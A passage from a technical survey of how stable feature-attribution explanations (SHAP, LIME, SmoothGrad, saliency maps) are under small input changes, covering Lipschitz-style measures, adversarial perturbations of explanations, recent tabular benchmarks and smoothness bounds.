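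In an image example with an even larger search space, Boetius and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, divided a picture of a 2 into an 8-by-8 grid of patches, and asked how much each patch contributed to the score for "4". There are $2^{64}$ sets of patches, more than $10^{19}$, but the algorithm found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across many of the sets. The choice of reference probably helped, since hidden patches were turned black and much of an MNIST picture is black already, so hiding those patches changes nothing. This shortcut would not be available for a photograph with a varied background.

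For everyday use, a sampling estimator is much faster than computing exact values, and its error is often acceptable. The speed advantage can disappear if the user also wants to know how large the error is. Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times, at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, to measure how much its results varied. This took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, compared with 25 seconds for the exact values. On the other two datasets, the times were about equal. Developers of estimators can also use exact values to check their estimates on neural networks with more than 20 features.

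All these guarantees bound the distance between the computed scores and a target that depends on the chosen reference data for SHAP or kernel width for LIME. A certificate shows that the software has computed the defined quantity correctly, but not that the quantity is useful. Amoukou and Brunel prove that even exact Shapley values can give credit to features that play no part in the prediction.

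## How explanations change when the input changes slightly

Exact calculation removes run-to-run variation, but explanations of two almost identical inputs can still differ. A lender might approve two applicants whose files differ only by a rounding error in income, yet give them quite different reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of this sensitivity that researchers still use in their 2018 workshop paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*.

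"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons why similar inputs should have similar explanations. First, an explanation that is valid around an input, and not just at that single point, should stay roughly constant nearby. Second, people can use a stable explanation in place of the complicated model, at least to predict its output for similar inputs.

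### The local Lipschitz estimate

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of attributions for the input $x$. Mathematicians call $\Phi$ locally Lipschitz if every point $x_0$ has a distance $\delta$ and a number $L$ such that

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\|\le L\,\|x-x_0\|\quad\text{whenever}\quad\|x-x_0\|<\delta.$$

So $L$ limits how fast the attributions can change near $x_0$. Both $L$ and $\delta$ can vary from point to point, because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations. To estimate $L$ at an input $x_i$, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search a ball $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ of radius $\epsilon$ for the neighbour with the largest ratio:

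$$\hat L(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}\frac{\|\Phi(x_i)-\Phi(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i-x_j\|_2}.$$

(The paper prints "argmax" here, which would return the neighbour itself instead of the ratio.)

For example, suppose two loan applications are 0.05 apart and have attributions $(0.9,\,0)$ and $(0.1,\,0.8)$. Both pairs add up to 0.9, so the two applicants could have the same score. The attributions differ by $(0.8,-0.8)$, which has length of about 1.13, or about 22.6 times the distance between the applications.

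Whether a ratio of 22.6 is high depends on the units, since writing the attributions in percentage points would raise it to about 2,260. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. These comparisons also need care, because different methods report different quantities. For the linear model $f(x)=10x$, for example, gradient and Shapley explanations are both exact but have different ratios. The gradient is 10 everywhere, so its ratio is 0. The Shapley value is 10 times the difference between $x$ and its average in the reference data, so its ratio is 10.

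For discrete data, where tiny changes make little sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum only over other test examples within the radius. This version is easy to compute once the explanations exist, and it compares only real cases. However, it can't detect a jump in the explanation between an input and a neighbour that isn't in the test set.

The continuous version takes a lot of computation, because every neighbour needs its own explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a search technique that picks each new trial point based on the results so far. They set the radius to 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Such a short search can easily miss the worst neighbour and so underestimate the maximum. LIME's sampling error inflates the estimate instead, because dividing by a tiny distance magnifies the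 error.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on artificial data with two features. LIME and SHAP gave fairly stable explanations for the linear classifier. For the neural network, their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs, and the two methods often disagreed.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested only LIME and SHAP on real tabular data, because the other methods in their study needed access to the model's internals. They trained random forests on standard datasets from the UCI repository. In the Boston data, for instance, their search found two extremely close inputs with considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, whose features are categorical, they trained a logistic regression and used the discrete version of the estimate on about 600 test cases.

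These results are hard to interpret because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's estimate doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, although they describe the input changes they have in mind as too subtle to affect the prediction much. A random forest's output is constant except at the thresholds of its trees, where it jumps, so the worst neighbour may well be an input that the forest scores differently.

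Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to a handwritten digit from MNIST. The probability predicted by a convolutional network barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion (which covers parts of the image and records the change in score). When they searched for worst-case changes to 100 digits, every method was sensitive, most notably LIME, even though it had a smaller search budget. LIME explains an image by selecting a few patches, so a slight change in the image can replace one whole patch with another in the explanation.

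For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an altered version that looked almost the same. A ResNet, a deep image classifier, gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other. But the saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score, were very different. The search was too slow on photographs this large to repeat over a whole dataset, so this example shows that such differences can occur, but not how often.

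### When an explanation should jump

Explanations can be correct even when this ratio is large. Suppose a model returns the larger of two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. Its output is 1 at both $(1,\,0.98)$ and $(0.98,\,1)$. Near the first point only $x_1$ affects the output, so the gradient is $(1,0)$. Near the second only $x_2$ does, so the gradient is $(0,1)$. Both gradients are correct, but they are 1.41 apart while the points are only 0.028 apart, so the ratio is 50. In general, if the two features differ by $t$, the ratio approaches $2/t$ as the neighbour approaches the diagonal from the other side, and this limit grows without bound as $t$ shrinks.

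Shapley values for the same model, with $(0,0)$ as the reference, change only from $(0.51,\,0.49)$ to $(0.49,\,0.51)$, a ratio of 1. This doesn't make them better than the gradients, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the current input, while the Shapley values divide up the whole rise in the model's output from the reference to that input.

Shapley values can also jump if the model has thresholds. Suppose another lender approves anyone with an income of at least 50,000 or a good payment record, and the reference applicant has neither. An applicant with a good record and an income of 49,900 scores 1, and the Shapley values attribute the whole point to the payment record. If the income rises to 50,100, the score is still 1, but each feature gets 0.5. The explanation changes because SHAP also runs the model on mixtures of the applicant and the reference, and the applicant's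 income alone is now enough for approval. The new explanation therefore reflects a real change in the applicant's position, even though the decision is the same.

Of the two arguments for robustness, the one about predicting similar inputs still holds for gradients. If the gradient's ratio stays below $L$ within a radius $r$ of the input, then extending a straight line from the input predicts the model's output with an error of at most $Lr^2/2$. With $L=2$ and $r=0.1$, the error is at most 0.01. Near the diagonal of the "larger of two" model there is no such useful bound, and the straight line from $(1,\,0.98)$ is off by as much as 0.12 within a radius of 0.1. The large ratio there is therefore a good reason not to extrapolate. But a low ratio only helps if the explanation is also right about the model, as the constant "serial number" explanation showed.

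A more awkward problem for the argument that a valid explanation stays constant is that an explanation can be valid at an input precisely because it changes at nearby inputs. If we replace the gradient near the diagonal with $(0.5,\,0.5)$, the explanation stays constant there, and from $(1,\,0.98)$ it predicts the output to within 0.07 throughout the same radius, which is better than the gradient does. But if $x_1$ alone rises by 0.01, the output also rises by 0.01, while the constant explanation predicts a rise of only 0.005.

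Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise a similar objection and answer that the right standard depends on the purpose. Their example is an image classifier that relies on the object and, for some inputs, on background noise. Someone debugging the classifier wants to know everything that influenced its output, including the noise. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it predicts needs to know which features the model uses consistently. They suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be more robust than the model itself.

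This answer is sensible, but it has a drawback that depends on who reads the explanation. If the model used the background to reject a case, an explanation that omits the background gives the affected person the wrong reason. Smoother explanations are easier to defend when the model itself is smooth, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also proposed training neural networks with this in mind.

### Measures that allow for changes in the model

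In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argued that an explanation *should* change where the model behaves differently. They trained a small neural network on artificial data arranged in circles and altered some inputs slightly. The network put each altered input in the same class as the original, but its internal representation of some of them resembled the other class, which a comparison of only inputs and predicted labels would miss.

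They proposed three measures, which all use the percentage change in each attribution and only compare inputs with the same predicted class. Relative input stability divides the change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input. Relative representation stability divides it by the percentage change in a hidden layer of the network. Relative output stability divides it by the change in the network's raw output scores $h$, called logits:

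$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\bigl(\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)},$$

where the division inside the numerator is feature by feature and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator above zero. A high value means an unstable explanation.

Percentages make methods with different scales easier to compare, and they give the same result whether attributions are measured in probabilities or percentage points. But they give a lot of weight to features with tiny attributions. If the attributions go from $(0.9,\,0.01)$ to $(0.9,\,0.03)$, the numerator is 2. If they go to $(0.45,\,0.01)$ instead, it is only 0.5, even though the main feature has lost half its attribution.

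Relative output stability also fails in the example of the lender with the income threshold. The applicant's explanation goes from $(0.5,\,0.5)$ to $(0,\,1)$ when income drops back below 50,000, so the numerator is 1.41. If the output is taken to be the score, it doesn't change, so the denominator is $\epsilon_{\min}$. If $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 0.001, the ratio is about 1,400, although both explanations are exact. Relative representation stability would do better with a neural network that has a hidden unit for the income threshold, because that unit changes along with the explanation. But the user then needs access to the network's internals and has to choose a layer.

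Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, and added random attributions as a control. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on German Credit, COMPAS and the Adult income data, and made 50 altered copies of each of 100 test inputs. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input, did best on the measures that take the model into account, by 12.7% on average. The researchers also proved that relative input stability can't exceed relative representation stability multiplied by constants that depend on the network. On the Adult data, this upper limit was on average 233% above the measured value.

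A narrower definition, which Conti and colleagues quote in their survey of earlier work, requires only that an explanation change little when *unimportant* features change slightly. Even this definition fails for a model that returns the larger of two features. At $(1,\,0.98)$ the second feature counts as unimportant because its gradient is zero, but raising it by 0.03 makes it the only feature that affects the output.

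Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, objected that the local Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit, which makes it hard to compare across datasets and models. Their score lies between 0 and 1 and averages over a neighbourhood instead of taking the worst case. They also chose altered inputs that resemble real data. One of their requirements for a good score is that it be higher for such inputs than for unrealistic ones, so a higher score on realistic inputs is partly a matter of definition. They left LIME and SHAP out of their tests because earlier studies had found them unstable.

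Unrealistic inputs are a serious concern, though. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* that a small change can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The model's prediction may then be unreliable, and nobody can tell whether the model or the explanation has failed.

Rahnama and colleagues tested explanation methods on models simple enough that the correct explanation is known. In a logistic regression, each feature contributes its weight times its value to the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and a third method with these true contributions on 20 datasets and concluded that accuracy and robustness are separate properties. A feature's true contribution changes whenever its value does, so a perfectly accurate explanation of this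 kind cannot be completely insensitive to changes in the input.

### Attacks on saliency maps

Researchers had found similar jumps in explanations of images before Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published their measure. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to an image that people could not see but that would alter its explanation. They limited how much each pixel could change and required the classifier's predicted label to stay the same.

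The experiments used three attacks. One reduced the importance of the pixels that had originally mattered most, another moved the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible, and the last concentrated importance in a region of the attacker's choice. Each attack changed the image in up to 300 small steps and kept the version that best met its aim without changing the classifier's label. The attacks targeted simple gradients, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference image) and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference back through the network). The main test used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet. The attacks could greatly change the explanations from all three methods.

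Ghorbani and colleagues explain this with the same geometry as in the "larger of two features" example. A neural network with many parameters has a decision boundary made of many nearly flat pieces, and near a join between two pieces a tiny step can turn the gradient from horizontal to vertical. If so, a different saliency map may still accurately describe the gradient at the new point. The instability is still a practical worry, though, and Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the highlighted region of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy. The map is useless to her if invisible noise can move that region.

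The attacks don't show how often ordinary noise would change an explanation as much, because the attacker picks the worst change to the input. They also keep only the label fixed, so the classifier's confidence can change. If the label's probability dropped from 0.95 to 0.55, some change in the explanation would be appropriate.

### Measurements on tabular classifiers in 2026

Recent studies have measured input sensitivity on the kind of data businesses most often explain with LIME and SHAP. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) used datasets on telephone customers who might cancel, German loan applicants, and employees who might resign. They scaled the features and trained four kinds of tree-based classifier on each dataset. They then added random noise of about 3% to the scaled numerical features of 100 test cases and explained 20 noisy copies of each case.

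Their score compares the average change in an explanation with the explanation's original size. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means a change at least as large as the original explanation. The score weights features by importance, so the second most important feature counts half as much as the first, the third counts one third as much, and so on. The pair of attributions from the loan example, $(0.9,\,0)$ and $(0.1,\,0.8)$, would score 0. The table gives the average scores for classifiers trained on the original data.

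| Classifier | Customers, SHAP | Customers, LIME | Loans, SHAP | Loans, LIME | Employees, SHAP | Employees, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.829 | 0.973 | 0.791 | 0.936 | 0.745 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.969 | 0.713 | 0.961 | 0.652 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.936 | 0.524 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.812 | 0.894 | 0.654 | 0.808 | 0.669 |

SHAP scored higher than LIME in every pairing. Part of the gap probably comes from LIME's sampling error, which these exact SHAP values don't have. Running LIME several times on each unaltered case would have shown how much its explanations vary even when the input stays the same.

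A model that has learned little can also get a high score. The random forest for employees has a SHAP score of 0.936 and an accuracy of 83.7%, but predicting that everyone stays would be right about 83.9% of the time, because only 16.1% of employees resigned. Văduva and colleagues retrained the classifiers with SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rarer class. The forest became better at finding employees who resigned, and its SHAP score fell to 0.772. LightGBM's score fell from 0.936 to 0.700, and for some employees it was 0.

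The noise could also change the predictions, which Văduva and colleagues measured separately. For random forests, cases with stable predictions also tended to have stable explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For the other three classifiers, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44, and in many cases the explanation changed a lot while the prediction barely changed. They take this as evidence that their score measures something specific to explanations. It does, but because the Shapley values are exact, even these changes reflect the model's behaviour, as they did for the applicant whose income crossed 50,000.

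Smaller noise did not make the changes proportionally smaller. On the customer data (with SMOTE), LightGBM scored 0.882 with 1% noise and 0.761 with 10%, so the average change only doubled when the noise grew tenfold. One might expect this if even slight noise pushes many cases across a threshold in some tree. The result also means that a ratio like the local Lipschitz estimate would be higher for smaller perturbations, so readers can't directly compare ratios from studies that used different noise levels.

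Văduva and colleagues also calculated the local Lipschitz estimate and converted it to a scale on which 1 is perfectly stable. Random forests averaged 0.839, CatBoost 0.307, and the other two about 0.15. Văduva and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable but unimportant features, which their score mostly ignores. Units may be another reason. Rajhans and Khawarey note in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) that the standard software reports SHAP values as probabilities for random forests and as log odds for XGBoost. A change of 1 in log odds moves a probability by at most about 0.25, so the same change in a prediction is at least four times as large in the units used for XGBoost.

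Rajhans and Khawarey measured how SHAP values move when an attacker alters the input to classifiers that detect phishing sites and network attacks. One attack, ZOO, estimates gradients from small changes in the model's output. XGBoost's output is flat almost everywhere, so ZOO has no gradient to follow and its changes amount to random noise. XGBoost's average accuracy on phishing sites was 0.980 under this attack and 0.981 without it, so hardly any predictions can have changed, but the SHAP values still moved substantially. Under a stronger attack that doesn't need gradients, average accuracy fell to 0.362, so many of the explanations were for changed predictions.

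Their stability index measures how early the SHAP values move as the attack gets stronger, not how far they move. It is based on the average change over ten attack strengths, from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, as a share of the change at full strength. If the change grows steadily, the index is 0.5. If the change reaches its full size at the weakest nonzero attack, the index is about 0.056, however small that full size is. XGBoost got this score on encrypted network traffic. Under ZOO, random forests scored higher than XGBoost on all four datasets, but when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the work with five random seeds, the order held every time on only one dataset. With the stronger attack, XGBoost scored higher on the encrypted traffic, even though its SHAP values moved about ten times as far as the random forest's, without adjusting for the different units the two models'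 values are in.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ranks LIME and SHAP in the opposite order from Văduva and colleagues. LIME was generally the most stable of three methods under small perturbations. In one group of cases with F1 scores between 90 and 95, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.181, compared with 1.362 for KernelSHAP. These figures don't show whether the predictions also changed.

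LIME's wide neighbourhood could produce such a result. For the model that returns the larger of two features, suppose LIME draws a very large number of samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ around the input and weights them equally. Its coefficients then change at a rate of at most $0.56/s$, so the ratio never exceeds 0.56 with $s=1$ but can reach 5.6 with $s=0.1$. A wide neighbourhood smooths out the jump at the diagonal, so the coefficients show less clearly which feature is larger. Scale could also matter. Văduva and colleagues divide each change by the size of the explanation, and without that step a method that produces small numbers looks stable.

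Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the method that produced them. They tested the effect of further training the model, not of altering its inputs. They compared the highlighted areas of 2,430 chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, using only images that all three of their networks classified correctly both times. With the explanation method LayerCAM, the areas overlapped more for the InceptionV3 network (0.777) than for DenseNet201 (0.699). With Grad-CAM++, a related method, they overlapped less for InceptionV3 (0.643) than for DenseNet201 (0.690).

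## Bounding explanation changes by making models smoother

Explanations often jump because the classifier itself changes abruptly, as it does for the applicant whose income crosses 50,000. If a classifier's score can only change slowly, and an explanation averages that score, then the explanation can only change slowly too. Several researchers have turned this idea into theorems of the form

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|,$$

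where $K$ depends on the classifier and the explanation method. The local Lipschitz estimate searches for a bad neighbour and so can only show that $K$ must be at least a certain size. These theorems give an upper limit.

Sarpong and Commey list a property of this kind among the axioms that researchers have proposed for attributions. The axiom requires only that some finite $K$ exists, so a $K$ of a million would satisfy it. A guarantee is useful only if someone can calculate $K$ for a real classifier and $K$ is small enough to rule out a noticeable change in the explanation.

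### Averaging over a neighbourhood

SmoothGrad averages gradients over a neighbourhood whose size depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its Gaussian noise. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared it with C-LIME, a simplified LIME for numerical features. C-LIME draws samples from the same Gaussian distribution, weights them equally and fits a linear model without a penalty. With unlimited samples, the two methods give the same explanation:

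$$\Phi_i(x)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i,\,f(a))}{\sigma^2},\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I).$$

When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the cloud of samples moves with it. If the move is small compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds mostly overlap, and only the part that doesn't overlap can change the average. For two bell curves with centres $\delta$ apart, the area between them is at most $0.80\,\delta/\sigma$. So if no gradient is longer than $G$, the explanation changes by at most $0.80\,G/\sigma$ per unit of distance the input moves.

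Agarwal and colleagues state a smaller constant, $G/(2\sigma)$, but their proof mistakenly treats a standard inequality for half the area between the curves as a bound on the whole area. The "larger of two features" model violates the published bound. Its gradient has length 1, so the bound is $0.5/\sigma$, but its explanation can change at a rate of $0.56/\sigma$. The theorem's main conclusion still holds with the larger constant.

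Suppose a health-risk score equals the distance between a patient's blood reading and the healthy value, so $f(x)=|x|$ in standardised units. The gradient is 1 above the healthy value and −1 below it, so $G=1$. The table compares a narrow and a wide neighbourhood.

| | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Published limit on the rate of change | 5 | 0.5 |
| Corrected limit | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Coefficient for a reading of 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.24 |
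| Coefficient for a reading of −0.3 | −0.997 | −0.24 |

The wide neighbourhood has a limit ten times lower, but its explanation is wrong for this patient. At a reading of 0.3, a small increase raises the risk by the same amount. The wide average shows about a quarter of that effect, because 38% of its samples fall on the other side of the healthy value, where the slope has the opposite sign.

Yeh and colleagues also found that smoothing helps only up to a point. As they increased SmoothGrad's radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity eventually rose. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls the distortion from smoothing an explanation with a surrogate the "explanation gap" and measures it for several methods.

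The bound is easier to judge as a share of the largest possible explanation. An average of gradients can't be longer than $G$, so a move of length $\delta$ changes the explanation by at most $0.80\,\delta/\sigma$ of that maximum. For two patients 0.1 apart, this is 8% with $\sigma=1$ and 80% with $\sigma=0.1$. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound only when the inputs are much closer together than the width of the neighbourhood.

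With many features, a neighbourhood of that width is no longer local. Agarwal and colleagues ran their main experiments with $\sigma=1$, including one on 15 standardised features of Polish companies. In that experiment, a typical sample lies about 3.9 from the company being explained, while two randomly chosen companies are typically about 5.5 apart.

Finding $G$ for a large network is hard, but if a classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, we can limit how fast its explanations change without knowing $G$. Averaging the scores over the Gaussian cloud produces a function whose slope changes at a rate of at most $0.48/\sigma^2$. This limit holds for C-LIME even when the classifier is a random forest, which has no useful gradient. The vector of coefficients also has a length of at most $0.40/\sigma$. With $\sigma=1$, the explanations of two inputs 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.048, compared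 with a maximum length of 0.40. With $\sigma=0.1$, they can differ by up to 4.8 and the maximum length is 4.0, so the guarantee is almost useless.

These limits apply to an infinite number of samples. Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed to come close to them, but their formula contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can use it to choose a sample size. For C-LIME and a small target error, the bound grows at least ten thousandfold when $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1. But in their experiments with small neural networks, the explanations converged faster with a smaller $\sigma$, and SmoothGrad and C-LIME roughly agreed after about 100 samples.

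However, most LIME users don't run C-LIME, and the theorem doesn't cover the standard software's default method for tabular data. That method sorts numerical features into bins, so two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get quite different explanations no matter how close they are.

### Bounds for methods that remove features

SHAP doesn't average over a Gaussian cloud, so its stability has to come from the classifier. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) assumes that the classifier's scores for any two inputs a distance $\delta$ apart differ by at most $L\delta$, where $L$ is a constant.

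To compute $v(S)$, SHAP replaces the unknown features of both applicants with the same reference values. The resulting mixtures differ only in the known features, so their scores also differ by at most $L\delta$. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such averages, so it can change by at most $2L\delta$, and so can a Shapley value, which averages marginal contributions. Combining the changes for all $d$ features gives

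$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2\le 2L\sqrt d\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

The same bound holds for occlusion, but for LIME the constant depends on the weights, the penalty and the intercept. Lin and colleagues show that the factor $2\sqrt d$ is the same for every linear rule that keeps each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Changing how SHAP averages contributions therefore won't lower this bound, but making the classifier smoother will.

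For a logistic regression, $L$ is easy to compute because it is at most the length of the coefficient vector divided by 4. Lin and colleagues generated data with four features and the coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1. A classifier with exactly those coefficients has $L\approx1.48$, so the bound on Shapley values is about 5.9 times the distance between the inputs. They trained a logistic regression on 500 samples and compared explanations for 2,500 pairs of original and altered inputs. Every observed change stayed within the bound, usually well below it.

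The bound is loose partly because $2\sqrt d$ allows every feature's attribution to change by the maximum at once. In a linear model, the attributions together can never change by more than $L\delta$, so with 20 features the bound is almost nine times too high. The theorem also uses the steepest slope anywhere, even if the classifier is nearly flat around the input.

For a deep network, multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance gives a quick upper bound on $L$. Suppose a classifier has four layers that can each triple distances, and its activation functions don't stretch them further. Then $L$ is at most 81, and with 20 features $K$ is about 724. To guarantee that the Shapley values change by less than 0.1 in total length, two inputs would have to be within about 0.00014 of each other. More careful calculations can give a smaller $L$, but they take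 a lot of computation for realistic networks. A random forest or a lending rule with a fixed income threshold has no finite $L$, so the theorem doesn't apply to the tree models that many SHAP users explain.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that a related bound can't be improved without further assumptions. This bound multiplies how fast the output can change with the input by how fast the explanation can change with the output, and the proof constructs a case that meets it exactly. But the bound assumes that the explanation changes only when the output does. The "larger of two features" model has the same output at $(1,\,0.98)$ and $(0.98,\,1)$ but different Shapley values, so no finite constant can limit how fast its explanation changes with its output.

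#### The effect of the removal rule

Everything so far assumes that replacement values don't depend on the known features. Lundberg and Lee's original rule, the conditional rule, takes them from cases that share the known values. Moving the applicant then also changes the distribution of replacement values, and the bound has to allow for both. Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with

$$L+2BM,$$

where $B$ is the largest absolute score and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the unknown features can change. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero. For two standardised Gaussian features and a classifier with $L=B=1$, their formula raises the constant from 1 to about 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5, 4.1 at 0.9 and 11 at 0.99. At a correlation of 1 the limit is infinite, even though the changes in their experiment stayed finite.

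The conditional rule gives the stronger guarantee when the model changes. If a retrained classifier $f'$ differs from $f$ by at most $\eta$ on every possible input, the Shapley values change by at most $2\eta\sqrt d$. Under the conditional rule, this bound holds as long as the two classifiers differ by at most $\eta$ on inputs that can really occur.

This difference matters for the lender whose retrained model uses only income. If half of all borrowers are good on both features and the rest are bad on both, the old and new models agree on every real applicant, so $\eta$ is 0 under the conditional rule. Both models give an approved applicant attributions of 0.25 for each feature, even though the new one never uses the payment record. With the original four reference applicants, SHAP also evaluates the models on mixtures such as a good income with a bad record, where their outputs are opposite,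 so $\eta$ is 1. The bound is then 2.83, far above the actual change of about 0.40.

The bound can be useful when the model changes only slightly. If a company compresses a classifier with 20 features and can prove that no score moves by more than 0.001, the vector of Shapley values can't move by more than about 0.009 in Euclidean distance. Proving the limit on scores takes some verification, since it must cover all the unrealistic inputs too, but the company doesn't need to know $L$.

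#### Training smoother networks

Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, usually lowers $L$. Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong weight decay on a white wine dataset and three image datasets. As the penalty grew, the attributions changed less under random input noise. Accuracy stayed about the same on the wine data, MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but a strong penalty could reduce accuracy on larger photographs.

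Making a classifier smoother can make its explanations smoother without making them less faithful, because the explanations are of the changed classifier. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. The more robust classifier had both lower sensitivity and lower infidelity for every explanation method they tested. Other researchers smooth a classifier by averaging its output over inputs with randomly masked features, and use this to certify selections of features.

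### Smoothness for most pairs of inputs

A single steep spot can ruin a bound that has to hold everywhere. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore ask how *often* the classifier is smooth. They draw pairs of inputs from the data, keep those within a distance $r$, and require that

$$P\bigl(|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|\ \big|\ \|x-x'\|\le r\bigr)\ge1-\alpha.$$

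They define an explainer's "astuteness" as the share of such pairs whose explanations differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs. They prove that SHAP's astuteness is at least $1-\beta$ for $\lambda=2L\sqrt d$, where $\beta\ge\alpha$. This value of $\lambda$ is the same constant as in Lin and colleagues' bound.

Anyone who can query a classifier can estimate $\alpha$ by testing pairs of inputs, even if the classifier is a random forest. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income of at least 50,000, and incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000. Among pairs of applicants whose incomes differ by less than 1,000, about 0.5% fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the other 99.5%, both applicants get the same score and the same explanation. But the failures all involve applicants within 1,000 of the threshold, who are probably among the most likely to ask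 for an explanation.

Estimating $\beta$ is harder. Khan and colleagues' version of SHAP replaces absent features with zeros, so the classifier also has to be smooth on inputs with many zeros, which may not occur in the data. The theorem assumes a distribution that includes these inputs. A classifier could be smooth on real customers and erratic on the artificial inputs, so a low $\alpha$ measured on real pairs doesn't establish a low $\beta$. For RISE, a method that averages the scores of inputs that retain a given feature, Khan and colleagues could prove their result only when smoothness holds for every pair.

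Their experiments used a linear classifier, a support vector machine and two neural networks on simulated, tabular and image data. They compared the measured astuteness with the value predicted from $\alpha$ and averaged the difference over a range of $\lambda$. The measured value was always higher, with an average gap of between 0.043 and 0.761 for SHAP. For the larger neural network on MNIST, the gap was 0.522, more than half of the possible range.

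They also set $r$ to the median distance between training examples, so half of all pairs counted as "nearby". This may be reasonable for testing an inequality, but two quite different customers can fall within that distance. A user who cares about nearly identical files would need a much smaller $r$ and enough data to find such pairs.

As Khan and colleagues expected, when they trained the larger network with a stricter limit on how far each layer could stretch distances, the explanations reached an astuteness of 1 at a smaller $\lambda$. In a separate comparison on four benchmark datasets, LIME was more astute than SHAP for every neural network, but SHAP was more astute for three of the four logistic regressions.

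### Self-explaining neural networks

A different approach is to build the explanation into the classifier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start with a linear model and let its coefficients depend on the input. They also allow it to use "concepts" in place of raw features:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its coefficient for this input. For tabular data, the concepts can be the features themselves. For images, a network learns the concepts, and the user sees the training examples in which each one is strongest. One concept learned from handwritten digits seemed to represent the diagonal strokes common in 7s. The classifier needs no separate explainer because it computes its prediction from these concepts and coefficients.

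This structure guarantees very little by itself. Wherever $x_1$ isn't zero, any function of the raw features can take this form if $\theta_1(x)=f(x)/x_1$ and all the other coefficients are zero. The explanation would then attribute every prediction entirely to the first feature, much like the "serial number" explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to the training objective:

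$$\mathcal L_\theta=\bigl\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_h(x)\bigr\|,$$

where $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the concepts. With raw features, this is simply the distance between the coefficients and the gradient. If the coefficients were constant, it would be zero. Training minimises the classification error plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, so here $\lambda$ controls how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up for stability.

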